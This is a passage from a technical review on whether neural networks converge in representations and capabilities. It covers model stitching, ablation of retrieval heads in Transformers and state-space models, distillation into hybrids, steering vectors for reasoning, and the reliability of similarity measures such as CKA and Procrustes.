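The experiments differ in how strongly they count against ordinary stitching. In the birdsong and random-cluster experiments, the map was trained on a task the receiver had never performed, whereas researchers normally train it on the receiver's own task. These results mainly show that a classifier's later layers can sort almost any well-separated groups. The first colour experiment is closer to normal practice, but the joined network could classify the test images correctly by either digit or colour. Testing it on images where the two conflict, such as a 7 on the colour used for 2, would show which one it uses.

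Smith and colleagues also found that stitching can't reliably rank representations by quality. The colour and digit networks each improved the other, with the colour network's accuracy rising from 68.6% to 98.5%. Stitching the digit network to itself raised its accuracy from 97.8% to 99.5%, so the stitching map was doing some of the task.

### Matching the receiver's own activations

One remedy changes how researchers train the map. In most of the experiments above, training rewarded any map that led to the right label. Direct matching instead asks the map to reproduce the activations that the receiver's own early layers would give for the same input:

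$$\min_T\ \mathbb{E}\left\lVert T(B_{\le\ell}(x))-A_{\le\ell}(x)\right\rVert$$

*How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2024) compared stitches trained on labels with direct matching on ten ResNets, a common kind of image classifier, and ten small vision Transformers. A similarity measure should at least rate each layer as more similar to itself than to any other layer in its network. Direct matching did this for every layer, but stitches trained on labels did it for only 64% of layers in the ResNets and 24% in the Transformers.

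The reason, much as Hernandez and colleagues had suspected, was that label-trained stitches gave the receiver's later layers unusual inputs that happened to produce the right labels. Balogh and Jelasity trained detectors to recognise each receiver's normal activations. In most cases, the detectors could completely separate these from the activations that the stitches produced.

Direct matching would also avoid one of Smith and colleagues' odder results. They cut a digit classifier in two and rejoined the halves with a stitch trained on labels moved up by one, so that the correct answer for a 7 was "8". The stitch learned this easily at the later cuts. Under direct matching, the best map would leave the activations unchanged, so the network would still classify a 7 as a 7.

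Direct matching is less convincing across networks. When Balogh and Jelasity used accuracy after direct matching to find the corresponding layer in a separately trained ResNet, they found the right one 66% of the time, compared with 35% for label-trained stitches and 96% for CKA. In Transformers, direct matching was right 12% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing among 12 layers. It also penalises differences along directions that the receiver's later layers ignore.

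### Checking what the donor treats as equivalent

Direct matching doesn't solve the problem of different cues. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, trained one network on ordinary photographs in ten classes and another on copies with an added pixel whose colour showed the class. On photographs without the pixel, the second network did only slightly better than chance. The researchers then used the second network as the donor and tested the joined network on images with the pixel. With every standard way of training the stitch, including direct matching, the two networks appeared highly similar in their deep layers. Both networks separate the same ten classes on those images, so a map between their representations is easy to find.

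Their remedy is to train the map on artificial images that the donor can't distinguish from real ones. For each training image *x*, they start from random noise and adjust it until the donor's activations at the cut almost match those for *x*. They train the map so that the joined network responds to the resulting image *x*′ as the receiver does, then test the network on real images.

The map receives nearly the same vector for *x* and *x*′, so it must give nearly the same output for both. It learns the right output for *x* if the receiver also responds similarly to both images, but the wrong one if the receiver responds to *x*′ as noise.

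With this method, the pixel network's similarity to the receiver quickly fell to chance as the cut moved deeper. Similarity fell more gradually for a donor that differed from the receiver only in its initial weights. The method also largely stopped the stitch from using pixel cues that neither network had learned. To check the artificial images, the researchers trained a map on them with the true labels. It behaved much like a map trained on real images, so the artificial images had kept the information that the donor encodes.

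A low score on this test is harder to interpret than a high one, because two networks might agree about every real photograph but respond differently to the artificial images, which can look nothing like photographs. Athanasiadis and colleagues found higher similarity among networks trained to resist adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to cause mistakes) than among ordinary networks. The test is useful for predicting behaviour on strange inputs, but it may understate how much ordinary networks agree on familiar ones. The study covers only image classifiers and has no independent measure of true similarity to check the scores against.

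### Transfer in both directions

Stitching in one direction can hide a difference in what two networks store. If one network stores (*t*, *a*) and another stores only *a*, the first can supply everything the second uses, but the second can't supply *t*. Requiring stitching to work in both directions reveals this difference. It doesn't reveal a difference in the cues the networks use, since Smith and colleagues' digit and colour networks could each replace the other's early layers.

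Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, proposes a stricter two-way test that exchanges only part of each network's state. It learns a rotation *Q* for each network that gathers the information affecting behaviour into a few coordinates. A mask *D* selects these coordinates. To transfer information from network *j* to network *i*, it computes

$$h_i^{\text{new}}=Q_i^{-1}\left[(I-D)\,Q_ih_i+D\,Q_jh_j\right]$$

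The first term keeps the part of network *i*'s state that is not being exchanged, and the second inserts the selected part of network *j*'s state. Suppose the task is to read some objects and then write the same number of response tokens. If network *i* has read three objects and network *j* has read seven, a successful exchange makes network *i* write seven tokens. Grant trains the rotations on exchanges in both directions and within each network, and reports the accuracy of the worst direction.

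One-way stitching between two small recurrent networks trained on this counting task worked almost perfectly through a map with only two dimensions. The extra conditions of the two-way method raised that number to about four. Grant's explanation is that a one-way map needs to find only one adequate state for each answer. It can also use parts of the donor's state that have no effect on the donor's own behaviour.

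Grant also compared the recurrent networks with two-layer Transformers. Both kinds could count up to 20 objects with over 99.99% accuracy, but swapping hidden states between them mostly failed, even though CKA and RSA suggested more similarity. The recurrent network carries its count forward in its state, while the Transformer recomputes the count at each step from the earlier tokens, so changing its state at one position doesn't change the count it computes later. Replacing the Transformer's stored keys and values as well might give a different result, because they hold the information it counts from.

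### Transfer between language models

There is much less evidence about transfer between released language models, and the probe that Usama and Chang transferred worked poorly. Grant fine-tuned copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to be toxic or nontoxic, and found that exchanging states worked better between two toxic copies than between a toxic copy and a nontoxic one. Exchanging states is much easier between copies of one model than between separately trained models.

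Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, trained a small nonlinear network to convert one model's middle-layer activations for a question into those of another, separately trained model. The study used four models. Qwen2-0.5B, Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B are decoder-only models, which read text from left to right. The fourth, FLAN-T5, has an encoder that reads text in both directions.

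In the first test, a conversion succeeded if the converted vector was closer to the target model's own vector for the same question than to any of its vectors for 19 other questions. Guessing would succeed 5% of the time. Conversion among the three decoder-only models succeeded 45% to 50% of the time, compared with 5% to 15% for an untrained converter. Conversion from Qwen2 to FLAN-T5 did no better than chance, although the two models' nearest neighbours overlapped three to six times as much as those of untrained copies.

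The second test inserted the converted vector into the target model while it completed the bare prompt "Answer:" with up to 25 tokens. The transfer counted as a success if the target's representation of that text was closer to its representation of the original question than to those of the other 19 questions. As a control, Cárdenas Piepereit inserted a vector from the wrong question. Each pair of models had 30 trials.

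| Donor and receiver | Success with the right question's vector | Success with the wrong question's vector |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B to Phi-3-mini | 23.3% | 0% |
| Qwen2-0.5B to Mistral-7B | 0% | 3.3% |
| Phi-3-mini to Mistral-7B | 0% | 3.3% |

The one positive result was seven successes in 30 trials, with a 95% interval from 10% to 40%. Its *p*-value after correction for three comparisons was 0.047, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. That *p*-value probably overstates the evidence, because the trials used only ten questions, three times each.

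The successful transfers also carried little more than a general topic. When the donor was given a question about the square of 9, Phi-3 wrote about the area of a triangle. When the question was about the number of wheels on a bicycle, it wrote about how many legs animals have. Cárdenas Piepereit therefore describes the result as transferring a "vehicle" (an activation pattern with a measurable effect) but not its meaning.

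The title attributes the differences to architecture, but the second test doesn't isolate its effect. All three models in that test are decoder-only Transformers, and Mistral was the receiver in both failures. Mistral is larger than Phi-3 and, unlike Phi-3, had no instruction training. The chosen layer may also have suited it less well. The experiment shows that converting a vector accurately isn't enough for it to affect the receiver's output. Conversion to Mistral was as accurate as conversion to Phi-3 in the first test, but the converted vectors had no detectable effect on what Mistral wrote.

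### What a successful transfer proves

A successful stitch shows that the receiver's readout can do the task on the tested inputs using what the map extracts from the donor. For a classifier, the map may extract only which of ten groups an input belongs to. Direct matching and the test with artificial images strengthen the result because they rule out some ways a map can succeed even when the two networks treat inputs differently.

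A successful stitch doesn't prove that the donor uses the information the stitch passes on. The donor's own later layers may never use it, as in the earlier example of a readout that ignores the answer. Networks with random weights are an extreme case. Smith and colleagues found that linear probes could recognise digits from an untrained network's activations with 98% accuracy at the earliest cut and 83% at the last, although the network itself can't recognise anything.

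Successful stitching doesn't prove that the networks have the same abilities, either. The pixel network passed the standard stitching tests but could barely classify an ordinary photograph. Similarly, when language models have different kinds of memory, a stitch that works on short questions doesn't show that a recurrent donor could supply a detail from early in a long document.

Failure is also ambiguous, because training may have missed a map that exists, and it is weaker evidence when the search was less thorough. Balogh and Jelasity think that when a label-trained stitch fails, this is good evidence that the two networks are functionally different, since such stitches succeed so easily. But Smith and colleagues trained their ImageNet stitches for only 20 passes through the data, without tuning, and think longer training might have made some of the failed early cuts work.

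To test whether the donor model itself relies on the information, researchers have to alter that model, for instance by removing one attention head, and check whether its answers change.

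## Removing or replacing components within a model

Researchers can test what a component contributes by changing it and leaving the rest of the model alone. They have repeatedly found that retrieval depends on a small part of a model, and that removing this part leaves general knowledge almost intact. These experiments have also made it harder to tell which abilities belong to a model and which come from the intervention.

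### Two heads that find the right letter

MMLU questions have four options labelled A to D, and the model has to reply with a letter, so it must both know the right answer and find the letter next to it. Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, found that language models find the letter in two steps. First, a "gather" head collects the letter and text of each option into the representation of the option's last token, the line break. An "aggregate" head in a later layer then attends from the end of the prompt to the four line breaks and gives the most weight to the one for the correct option.

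To find these heads, Bick and colleagues removed layers one at a time from the end of the Transformer Llama-3.1-8B. MMLU accuracy held up until they reached layer 17 of 32 (counting from 0). They then kept everything through layer 15, plus at most one head in each of layers 16 and 17.

| Heads kept in layers 16 and 17 | MMLU | Knowledge tests |
|---|---|---|
| Gather head and aggregate head | 66.3% | 39.1% |
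| Aggregate head only | 24.4% | 39.2% |
| Gather head only | 25.6% | 39.2% |
| Neither | 25.6% | 39.2% |

Switching off the aggregate head leaves every representation below it unchanged, but the model goes from passing MMLU to the level of guessing, which is 25%. The six knowledge benchmarks instead compare the probabilities a model gives to whole answers, so the model doesn't need to choose the letter of an answer.

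The steady knowledge score is weaker evidence than it looks, because guessing would give about 33% on those six benchmarks and the pruned model's score could not fall much further. Bick and colleagues infer from the model's high MMLU score that MMLU requires only limited knowledge, but a model needs some information about which answer is right to pick the correct letter 66% of the time. Removing the last 14 layers may instead have damaged the model's ability to assign sensible probabilities to whole answers.

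Their experiments on the complete model avoid this problem. They ranked its 1,024 heads by how much each mattered for looking up values in an artificial dictionary, then switched off the top 20. MMLU accuracy fell from 68.1% to 38.1% and accuracy on GSM8K's math problems from 27.3% to 9.4%, but the knowledge score fell only from 68.5% to 64.8%. No single head was indispensable in the complete model. With 20 dictionary entries, lookup accuracy was 85.6%, and it was still 62% without the aggregate head from the pruned model.

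### Why state-space models retrieve less sharply

Bick and colleagues found the same two steps in two state-space models, Falcon-Mamba-7B and Llamba-8B, the second of which was trained to imitate Llama-3.1-8B. To test whether these steps were enough for MMLU, they pruned the models and restricted the remaining gather heads to working within a single option and the remaining aggregate heads to using only the line breaks. Accuracy stayed close to that of the unmodified models.

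The state-space versions of these heads are less precise. Gather heads pick up information from neighbouring options, and aggregate heads spread some of their weight over the tokens around each line break. Bick and colleagues attribute this to the hidden state, which changes gradually and compresses earlier input.

The formulas for the two architectures suggest another reason. Suppose the four line breaks match a query with scores of 6, 1, 1 and 1. Attention exponentiates the scores, so the correct option gets 98% of the weight. A simple recurrent layer weights each item by its raw score, so the correct option gets only 67%. Decay doesn't help separate a line break from the token before it, because both have faded by nearly the same amount.

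State-space models partly compensate by using more heads. The pruned Llama needed one aggregate head to keep 98% of its MMLU score, while Llamba needed two to keep 95% and Falcon-Mamba needed four to keep 86%. When Bick and colleagues switched off 30 retrieval heads in the complete Llamba-8B, its MMLU accuracy fell by less than three points.

They also tested whether weak aggregation explains the gap between the architectures. They built a state-space copy of Llama one layer at a time, training each recurrent layer to reproduce the output of the corresponding Llama layer from the same input. The copy scored 64% on the knowledge tests, close to Llama's 69%, but only 33% on MMLU, compared with Llama's 67%. Training layers to match Llama's representations therefore preserved most of its knowledge but little of its ability to find the letter of the correct answer.

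Putting one of Llama's attention heads back into layer 17 raised the copy's MMLU accuracy from 33% to 44%, and adding a second raised it to 50%. For most other layers, replacing the whole layer made little difference or lowered the score.

This experiment shows where the copy is weakest, but it doesn't establish a limit on state-space models. The copy was never trained as a whole, so small errors in each layer could build up. The finished Llamba-8B was trained as a whole, and it scored 60.7% on MMLU without any attention. The gap between Llamba and Llama was much larger on SWDE, a test of extracting facts from web pages, where Llamba scored 20% and Llama scored 91%.

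### Converting Transformers into recurrent models

Engineers often convert a trained Transformer into a model that takes less compute to run by replacing some or all of its attention layers with recurrent ones. They keep most of the other weights and train the new model (the student) to imitate the original (the teacher). In *The Mamba in the Llama*, Wang, Paliotta and colleagues (2024) made four such students from Llama-3 8B, each with a different share of the original attention layers.

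| Attention layers kept | MT-Bench (chat, out of 10) | MMLU | PIQA (physical common sense) | GSM8K (math) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.64 | 45.2% | 76.8% | Not reported |
| 12.5% | 6.48 | 50.8% | 76.8% | 35.0% |
| 25% | 6.74 | 53.7% | 78.7% | 38.1% |
| 50% | 7.32 | 55.7% | 81.5% | 59.4% |

Restoring attention had little effect on common sense but a large effect on math. The teacher scored 8.00 on MT-Bench, a chat benchmark. On AlpacaEval, another chat benchmark, the student with half the attention layers scored 26.8% and its teacher scored 22.9%. The chat scores partly reflect other training, because the students also trained on new instruction data and examples of preferred answers.

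A student model needs far fewer attention heads if engineers choose the right ones to keep. Bick, Xing and Gu (*Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*, 2026) used the artificial dictionary to rank the 512 heads of a one-billion-parameter Llama model, then kept the most important ones and replaced the rest. With no attention heads, the student matched its teacher on the knowledge tests but kept only 49% of the teacher's average score on five tests the researchers call retrieval-heavy. With ten heads, it kept 95%. A student with all 512 heads and the same kind of training reached 98%.

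The ability that ten heads restored was quite specific, since two of the five tests account for most of that recovery. Accuracy rose from 13% to 99% on dictionary lookup and from 28% to 71% on SWDE. On the other three tests, which include MMLU and GSM8K, the student without attention had already kept about 83% of its teacher's average score.

*Distilling to Hybrid Attention Models via KL-Guided Layer Selection* (2025) points out that researchers who reported no loss from removing all attention had often relied on tests with short inputs, which missed the loss of long-context ability. On the long-context test RULER, scores rose steadily with the number of attention layers kept.

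Training also affects whether a model keeps its capabilities when its components are replaced. In *On-Policy Attention Linearization*, Raje, Nayak and colleagues (2026) replaced all but nine of the attention layers in each of two 36-layer Transformers. They first trained each new layer to reproduce the original model's hidden states. At that stage, the converted models wrote coherent text that was inaccurate and unrelated to the prompt, so closely imitating the original's representations layer by layer had not yet produced a usable model.

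Raje and colleagues next trained the students to match the teacher's predictions on existing text, and finally on text that the students had generated. The last stage addresses a weakness of recurrent layers. When a student makes a mistake, the mistake becomes part of the text and alters the layers' state, which can lead to further mistakes. A student trained only on existing text has not been trained to recover from its own mistakes.

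The student made from Qwen3-4B found every hidden item in almost all the retrieval tests, at lengths up to 32,000 tokens. An earlier conversion of the same model averaged 58%. The student had trained on artificial retrieval tasks of up to the same length, so these tests resembled its training. On math, it kept 83% of its teacher's average score, and the other student kept 93%. With equal amounts of training, a student trained on its own text scored 33% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult math competition, while one trained on existing text or the teacher's text scored about 17%. Some earlier failures therefore came from the training method rather than the recurrent layers.

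Keeping the attention layers doesn't guarantee that retrieval will last. *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs* (2026) reports that further training on chains of thought can substantially damage recall in converted hybrids that previously retrieved well. It suggests this happens because the training favours attention to nearby tokens. *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (2026) warns that conversion may also weaken a model's instruction-following and the behaviour that developers instil in later training.

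### Silencing attention in hybrids

In models that were hybrids from the start, retrieval depends mostly on attention. Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, tested whether two sizes of RecurrentGemma and the larger hybrid Jamba could find a fact hidden in unrelated text. When they set the output of every attention head to zero, all three models scored 0%. Repeating the text and the question in the prompt, which can help recurrent models, made no difference.

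Silencing all of Jamba's attention lowered its score by only 6.6 points on GLUE, a set of basic language tests, but by about 42 points on MMLU. With roughly 15% of its heads active, Jamba retrieved almost perfectly and lost only six points on MMLU. Bick and colleagues found the same pattern in the hybrid Zamba2-7B. Disabling aggregation in nine attention heads cut its MMLU accuracy from 64.3% to 34.9% and left its knowledge score at about 70%.

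Michalak and Abreu conclude that retrieval in hybrid models depends exclusively on attention. Their experiments show that the recurrent layers can't take over retrieval when attention is removed. But those layers were trained alongside attention and never had to retrieve anything by themselves, so the result is weak evidence of what recurrent layers could learn. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) makes the more qualified claim that recurrent layers suit knowledge and very short contexts, while attention is needed for recall beyond a few hundred tokens.

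### How recurrent layers direct the search

In hybrid models, which combine attention and recurrent layers, attention needs a query to retrieve anything, and the recurrent layers help build that query. In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) gave hybrids from the Qwen3.5 and Granite 4.0 families a dictionary of eight word pairs and asked for the partner of one word. Removing the first recurrent layer cut accuracy to 5% or less in every model, even though all the attention layers were intact.

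That result alone is poor evidence that the layer has a special role in retrieval, because damage so early in a network affects everything after it. In Qwen3.5-9B, zeroing the recurrent layers in the first block of three raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 10.6 to 1,059. When Zeng and colleagues replaced the block with a linear map applied to each token separately, retrieval was perfect again, so for this task the block only had to pass on the identity of each word.

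A later block, layers 16 to 18, determines what the model looks up. Zeng and colleagues prepared two prompts with the same dictionary but different questions. When they copied the block's output at the last token from the first prompt into the second, the model answered the first prompt's question 99% of the time. Copying the block's recurrent state just before the last token worked equally well. In Chen and colleagues' terms, the compact state determines what the model looks for in the searchable store.

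Removing this block left accuracy at 100%. The next attention layer's attention to the right entry fell from 0.83 to 0.06, but later attention layers still found the answer. A component can therefore control a model's answer without being necessary for it, and a researcher who only removed components would have missed this block's influence.

Zeng and colleagues also exchanged these blocks between models. Qwen and Granite were trained separately and use different recurrent designs, so the researchers fitted linear maps to connect their representations. Granite's one-billion-parameter model was 1% accurate without its own block and 92% accurate with the block from a small Qwen model. Replacing the block with a linear map gave only 24%, which answers the main objection to stitching, that the map might do the task by itself.

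This is strong evidence that independently trained models can share a working component as well as a geometry. But it covers only one simple task, and the exchange worked less well in one direction between the larger models. A shortened version of Qwen3.5-9B reached 46% with Granite's blocks, compared with 35% without any block and 75% with its own.

### Base models and their reasoning-trained versions

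A base model is trained only to predict text. Developers turn it into a reasoning model through further training, either by rewarding its own successful answers (reinforcement learning) or by having it imitate worked examples, usually from a stronger model. The reasoning model has the same architecture as the base model and starts from its weights, but becomes far better at math. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested how much of that improvement they could get without changing the base model's weights.

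They first used the trained model's internal activations to sort its sentences into 5 to 15 kinds of reasoning step, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each kind, they found a vector that pushed the base model towards that kind of step when added to its activations.

They then ran both models together on new problems. Where the two agreed on the next token, nothing changed. Where they disagreed, the trained model's activations determined which kind of step was due, and the researchers added the corresponding vector to the base model, which wrote the next token. They measured success as the share of the gap that steering closed:

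$$\text{recovery}=\frac{\text{steered base}-\text{base}}{\text{trained}-\text{base}}$$

Three of their pairs started from the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B. Their scores on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, were as follows.

| Further training | Base | Steered base | Trained model | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| Imitation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
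| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |

Across three math tests, recovery averaged 76% for the four models trained by reinforcement learning alone and 11% for the five whose training included imitation. Steering affected only about 5% to 12% of tokens in the first group. For two of these models, recovery fell from about 77% to between 20% and 28% when the researchers used vectors for randomly chosen kinds of step, and random vectors made the base model worse.

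Venhoff and colleagues conclude that the base model could already carry out the steps and that reinforcement learning mainly taught it when to use them, whereas imitation also teaches new kinds of step. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) is loosely consistent with their conclusion about reinforcement learning. It compares reasoning models mainly with ordinary instruction-trained ones, and reports that reasoning training greatly increases some behaviours and leaves others largely unchanged.

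The experiment makes it unlikely that reinforcement learning created all of the ability, since a handful of vectors could not contain the answers to hundreds of problems. But the steered model relied heavily on the trained model, which ran beside it throughout, identified every token where their outputs differed, and determined what kind of step should come next. The vectors and the small network that set their strength had also learned from the trained model's choices.

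On MATH-500 and a similar set of problems, steering closed only about 50 to 60% of the gap for the two larger models trained by reinforcement learning. The rest of the gap could reflect new ability or something that a few vectors can't express. The low recovery after imitation is ambiguous for the same reason, as Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge. All the tests were in math, so the finding may not extend to other kinds of reasoning.

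### Whose ability is it?

Chess players often find a winning combination once someone tells them one exists. Nobody tells them during a game, so a player who needs the hint will lose games that a stronger player wins. Both players can calculate the moves, but playing well also requires knowing when to look for a combination.

The same applies to the base model. If a capability is what a system can reliably do under stated resources, then Qwen2.5-32B's capability on MATH-500 is its own score of 61%, and the 82% belongs to a larger system that includes the trained model and the vectors. "The ability was already there" is a reasonable description of the separate steps, but not of solving the problems. This distinction matters to developers because teaching a model when to use skills it already has may take much less training than teaching the skills themselves.

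Vision-language models pass the output of an image encoder to a language model, which answers questions about the picture. In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025), Stephanie Fu and colleagues compared these models with simple readouts of their own encoders on tasks such as judging depth. The complete models did much worse and sometimes scored little better than chance. The visual information was still accessible inside the language model, which failed to use it.

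How much ability a model appears to lose when components are disabled can also depend on how a test asks for the answer. Bick and colleagues disabled 20 retrieval heads in Llama-3.1-8B and gave it the same science questions, from the ARC benchmark, in two formats. Accuracy fell from 54.9% to 47.3% when they compared the probabilities of the complete answers, and from 84.3% to 49.3% when the model had to reply in a conversation.

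## How to test for one kind of convergence without assuming the other

A fair test measures representations and capabilities separately, then checks whether one predicts the other. Researchers have compared similarity measures with behaviour, mainly to find out which measures to trust. Their results depend on what they counted as behaviour.

### Which similarity measures follow behaviour

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) set out the basic procedure in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*. They take a collection of networks or layers and use the most accurate one as the reference. For each of the others, they record how much its representation and its accuracy differ from the reference's. A good measure of representational distance should give a high rank correlation between these two differences, because it responds to changes that affect behaviour and ignores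 changes that don't.

CKA did badly on one simple version of this test. Ding and colleagues deleted directions from the last layer of the language model BERT, starting with those along which activations varied least. They had to delete 97% of the directions before the damaged layer's CKA similarity to the original fell below that of the same layer in a BERT trained from another random seed. By then, a probe's accuracy at classifying film reviews as positive or negative had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%.

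Procrustes distance was more sensitive. It rotates one representation to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the distance that remains:

$$d(X,Y)=\min_{R}\lVert X-YR\rVert_F^2$$

Here *R* can be any rotation or reflection, and *X* and *Y* are the activations after centring and scaling to a total size of 1. The distance ranges from 0 to 2. The distance crossed the same threshold after Ding and colleagues had deleted about 85% of the directions, when the probe's accuracy was 70%.

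Procrustes distance is more sensitive because, unlike CKA, it doesn't square the variances of the directions. For the earlier toy pair (10*t*, *a*) and (10*t*, *n*), whose CKA is 0.9999, the distance is 0.02, or 1% of its range. This shows the difference between the two more clearly than CKA does, but the difference would still be easy to overlook.

Ding and colleagues also tested whether the similarity of models' internal representations on ordinary sentences predicts accuracy on unusual ones. For BERT models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed, the rank correlation was 0.46 with CKA and 0.55 with Procrustes. When the pretraining seeds also varied, the correlations fell to about 0.24 for both measures on a test of antonyms, and to 0.12 with CKA and 0.07 with Procrustes on a test involving numbers.

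In *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024) compared predictions instead of accuracy gaps. For each of 20 datasets, they trained new linear readouts on the activations of 19 vision models, then measured how closely the readouts' answers and mistakes matched. This agreement correlated at 0.70 with Procrustes similarity, 0.66 with CKA and 0.53 with RSA, but only 0.30 with linear predictivity, which measures how well a linear regression can predict one model's activations from another's.

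Much of that agreement may reflect the easy contrast between trained and untrained models. The models included untrained versions of four architectures, and the behavioural measures separated these from trained models far better than they separated convolutional networks from Transformers. The readouts were also new, so, like probes, they don't show what each model itself does.

Two of the six tests in *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) compare models that differ only in their training seed. For BERT on film reviews, CKA, a measure of representational similarity, had a correlation of 0.48 with differences in individual outputs but −0.06 with differences in accuracy. Two models can be equally accurate and make different mistakes, so a measure may track differences in outputs but not in accuracy, or the reverse. None of the 24 measures did well throughout the benchmark. CKA ranked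 first for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs.

Another ReSi test evaluates how well a measure separates groups of models that learned to rely on artificial shortcuts to different degrees. CKA separated the groups perfectly for one image classifier but scored only 0.38 out of 1 for BERT. Researchers therefore can't rely on CKA alone to tell whether two language models use the same cues.

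| Study | Models | What counted as behaviour | Correlation with CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | BERT models with different seeds | Accuracy gap on unusual sentences | 0.12 to 0.46 |
| Bo and colleagues | 19 vision models, some untrained | Agreement between new linear readouts | 0.66 |
| Klabunde and colleagues | BERT models with different seeds | Accuracy gap on film reviews | −0.06 |
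| Klabunde and colleagues | BERT models with different seeds | Difference in individual outputs | 0.48 |

Khandait and Gerken (2026), in *From Layers to Networks*, improved some of these results by combining several layers of each network into one comparison. Their version of CKA raised the correlation with BERT's accuracy gaps from −0.06 to 0.43, and on the antonym test from 0.23 to 0.41. But the best choice of layers depended on the test, and ordinary CKA did better for the image classifier ResNet18 (0.36 compared with 0.17). The BERT figures on film reviews are imprecise because they come from 45 pairs of only ten models. Even 45 independent pairs would need a correlation of about 0.29 to reach statistical significance.

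Measures that fit a flexible map between systems can also fail to identify which system produced the data. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, fitted linear maps from 20 vision models to 4.5 million human judgments of which of three pictures is the odd one out. They then generated artificial judgments from each fitted model and refitted all 20 models to each set. The model that had produced the judgments came out best less than 80% of the time, even with millions of judgments. *Measuring the Measures* (2025) likewise reports that stricter measures are better at separating families of models, although a model's family isn't a measure of its behaviour.

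Procrustes and CKA are reasonable starting points for a comparison, but neither follows behaviour closely enough to replace a direct test of capability.

### Inputs that differ only in what the task needs

Suppose researchers want to know whether a Transformer and a state-space model represent a long document similarly for retrieval. If they used ordinary documents, differences in topic, style and length would dominate the similarity score. They can avoid this by using pairs of documents that are identical except for one value, such as the phone number in record 4,217. For state tracking, the paired inputs can differ in one early swap, and for reasoning, in one premise.

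For each pair, subtract one representation from the other and compare the differences across models:

$$\delta_i=h(x_i')-h(x_i)$$

Subtraction removes much of what the two inputs have in common. In the toy example, suppose the inputs in each pair share a topic but have opposite answers, in random order. Model A's differences are (0, 2) or (0, −2), depending on which answer comes first. Model B's second coordinate is noise, so its differences are unrelated to the answers. Over many pairs, the CKA between the two sets of differences is about 0, compared with 0.9999 for the original representations.

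Researchers should record activations at the point where the model has to answer. At the changed word, two models may match only because both have just read the same word. The test set also needs pairs in which an irrelevant detail changes. If the models look just as similar on those pairs, the similarity isn't specific to the task.

For measures that fit a map between models, Wu and Khosla fitted the map on unaltered sentences and kept it fixed when they altered the sentences, so it could not adapt to the change.

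### Baselines for the similarity score

A raw score of 0.80 means little without knowing what untrained models score and how high a score two very similar models would get. One way to include both is

$$s_{\text{rel}}=\frac{s-s_{\text{untrained}}}{s_{\text{seed}}-s_{\text{untrained}}}$$

Here *s*_untrained is the score for copies of the two models with random weights, and *s*_seed is the score for two trained models of the same architecture and size that differ only in their seed, averaged over the two architectures. If these baselines are 0.60 and 0.85, a score of 0.80 is 80% of the way from the first to the second. If the untrained baseline is 0.78 instead, the same score is only 29% of the way.

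The models should match in width and depth, and researchers should first apply the shuffling correction for chance similarity. If untrained copies score higher than trained ones, as they did in Usama and Chang's comparison, the measure is a poor choice for those inputs. Retraining a large language model with another seed is very expensive, so this baseline will usually have to come from smaller models.

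### Capability as a curve

A single accuracy score can hide a large difference in capability. Suppose model A gets 0.01% of swaps wrong in a state-tracking task, model B gets 0.1% wrong, and neither recovers from an error. If *p* is the chance of handling one swap correctly, accuracy after *n* swaps is *pⁿ*.

| Swaps | Model A | Model B | Items per model needed to detect the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
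| 10 | 99.9% | 99.0% | About 1,100 |
| 100 | 99.0% | 90.5% | About 100 |
| 1,000 | 90.5% | 36.8% | About 10 |

The models perform almost identically on ten swaps, and most benchmarks would show a tie. But model B's accuracy falls to 50% after about 690 swaps, and model A's only after about 6,900. Model B's error rate is ten times higher throughout, but ten swaps are too few for the difference to show clearly.

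Two models' accuracy curves can also separate suddenly. For example, a model with room for exactly 64 facts and a model with a growing cache could both retrieve perfectly up to 64 facts. With 256 facts, the first would get about 25% right, plus a few lucky guesses, while the second could still retrieve them all.

Researchers should measure how performance changes with the number of facts in retrieval tests, the length of the sequence in state-tracking tests, and the number of dependent steps in reasoning tests. They should increase the difficulty until at least one model clearly fails, because two models that both score near 100% or near zero will look alike even if their abilities differ. In reasoning tests, they can add irrelevant statements to the problems with fewer steps, so that text length stays the same as the number of steps grows.

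Averaging scores over difficulties can hide differences that the curve shows. A model that scores 95% on short problems and 65% on long ones has the same average as one that scores 80% on both.

### A fixed budget, with and without chain of thought

Both models need the same limits on input length, generated text and tools. Equal token counts don't mean equal computation, because an attention layer does more work per token as the text grows. Researchers should therefore report both token counts and computation.

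Researchers should run each task first with an immediate answer and then with a chain of thought under increasing token limits, such as 500 and 5,000. If a gap between the models in state tracking closes when they can write out each step, the models differ in what they can compute without intermediate text. If a gap in retrieval remains, one model has probably lost the information. Researchers should separately count answers that reach the token limit.

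Chain of thought also makes representations harder to compare. Each model writes its own text, so after a few sentences the models are no longer processing the same input. Giving both models the same written solution and comparing their representations at matching points solves this, although the solution may be one that neither model would have written.

### Whether the models use what they share

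If two models represent a phone number similarly just before they answer, researchers can use activation patching to check whether each model uses that representation. They run the model on two documents that differ only in the number, copy the number's representation from the first run into the second, and see whether the model then gives the first document's number. Copying the representation of an irrelevant detail should leave the answer unchanged.

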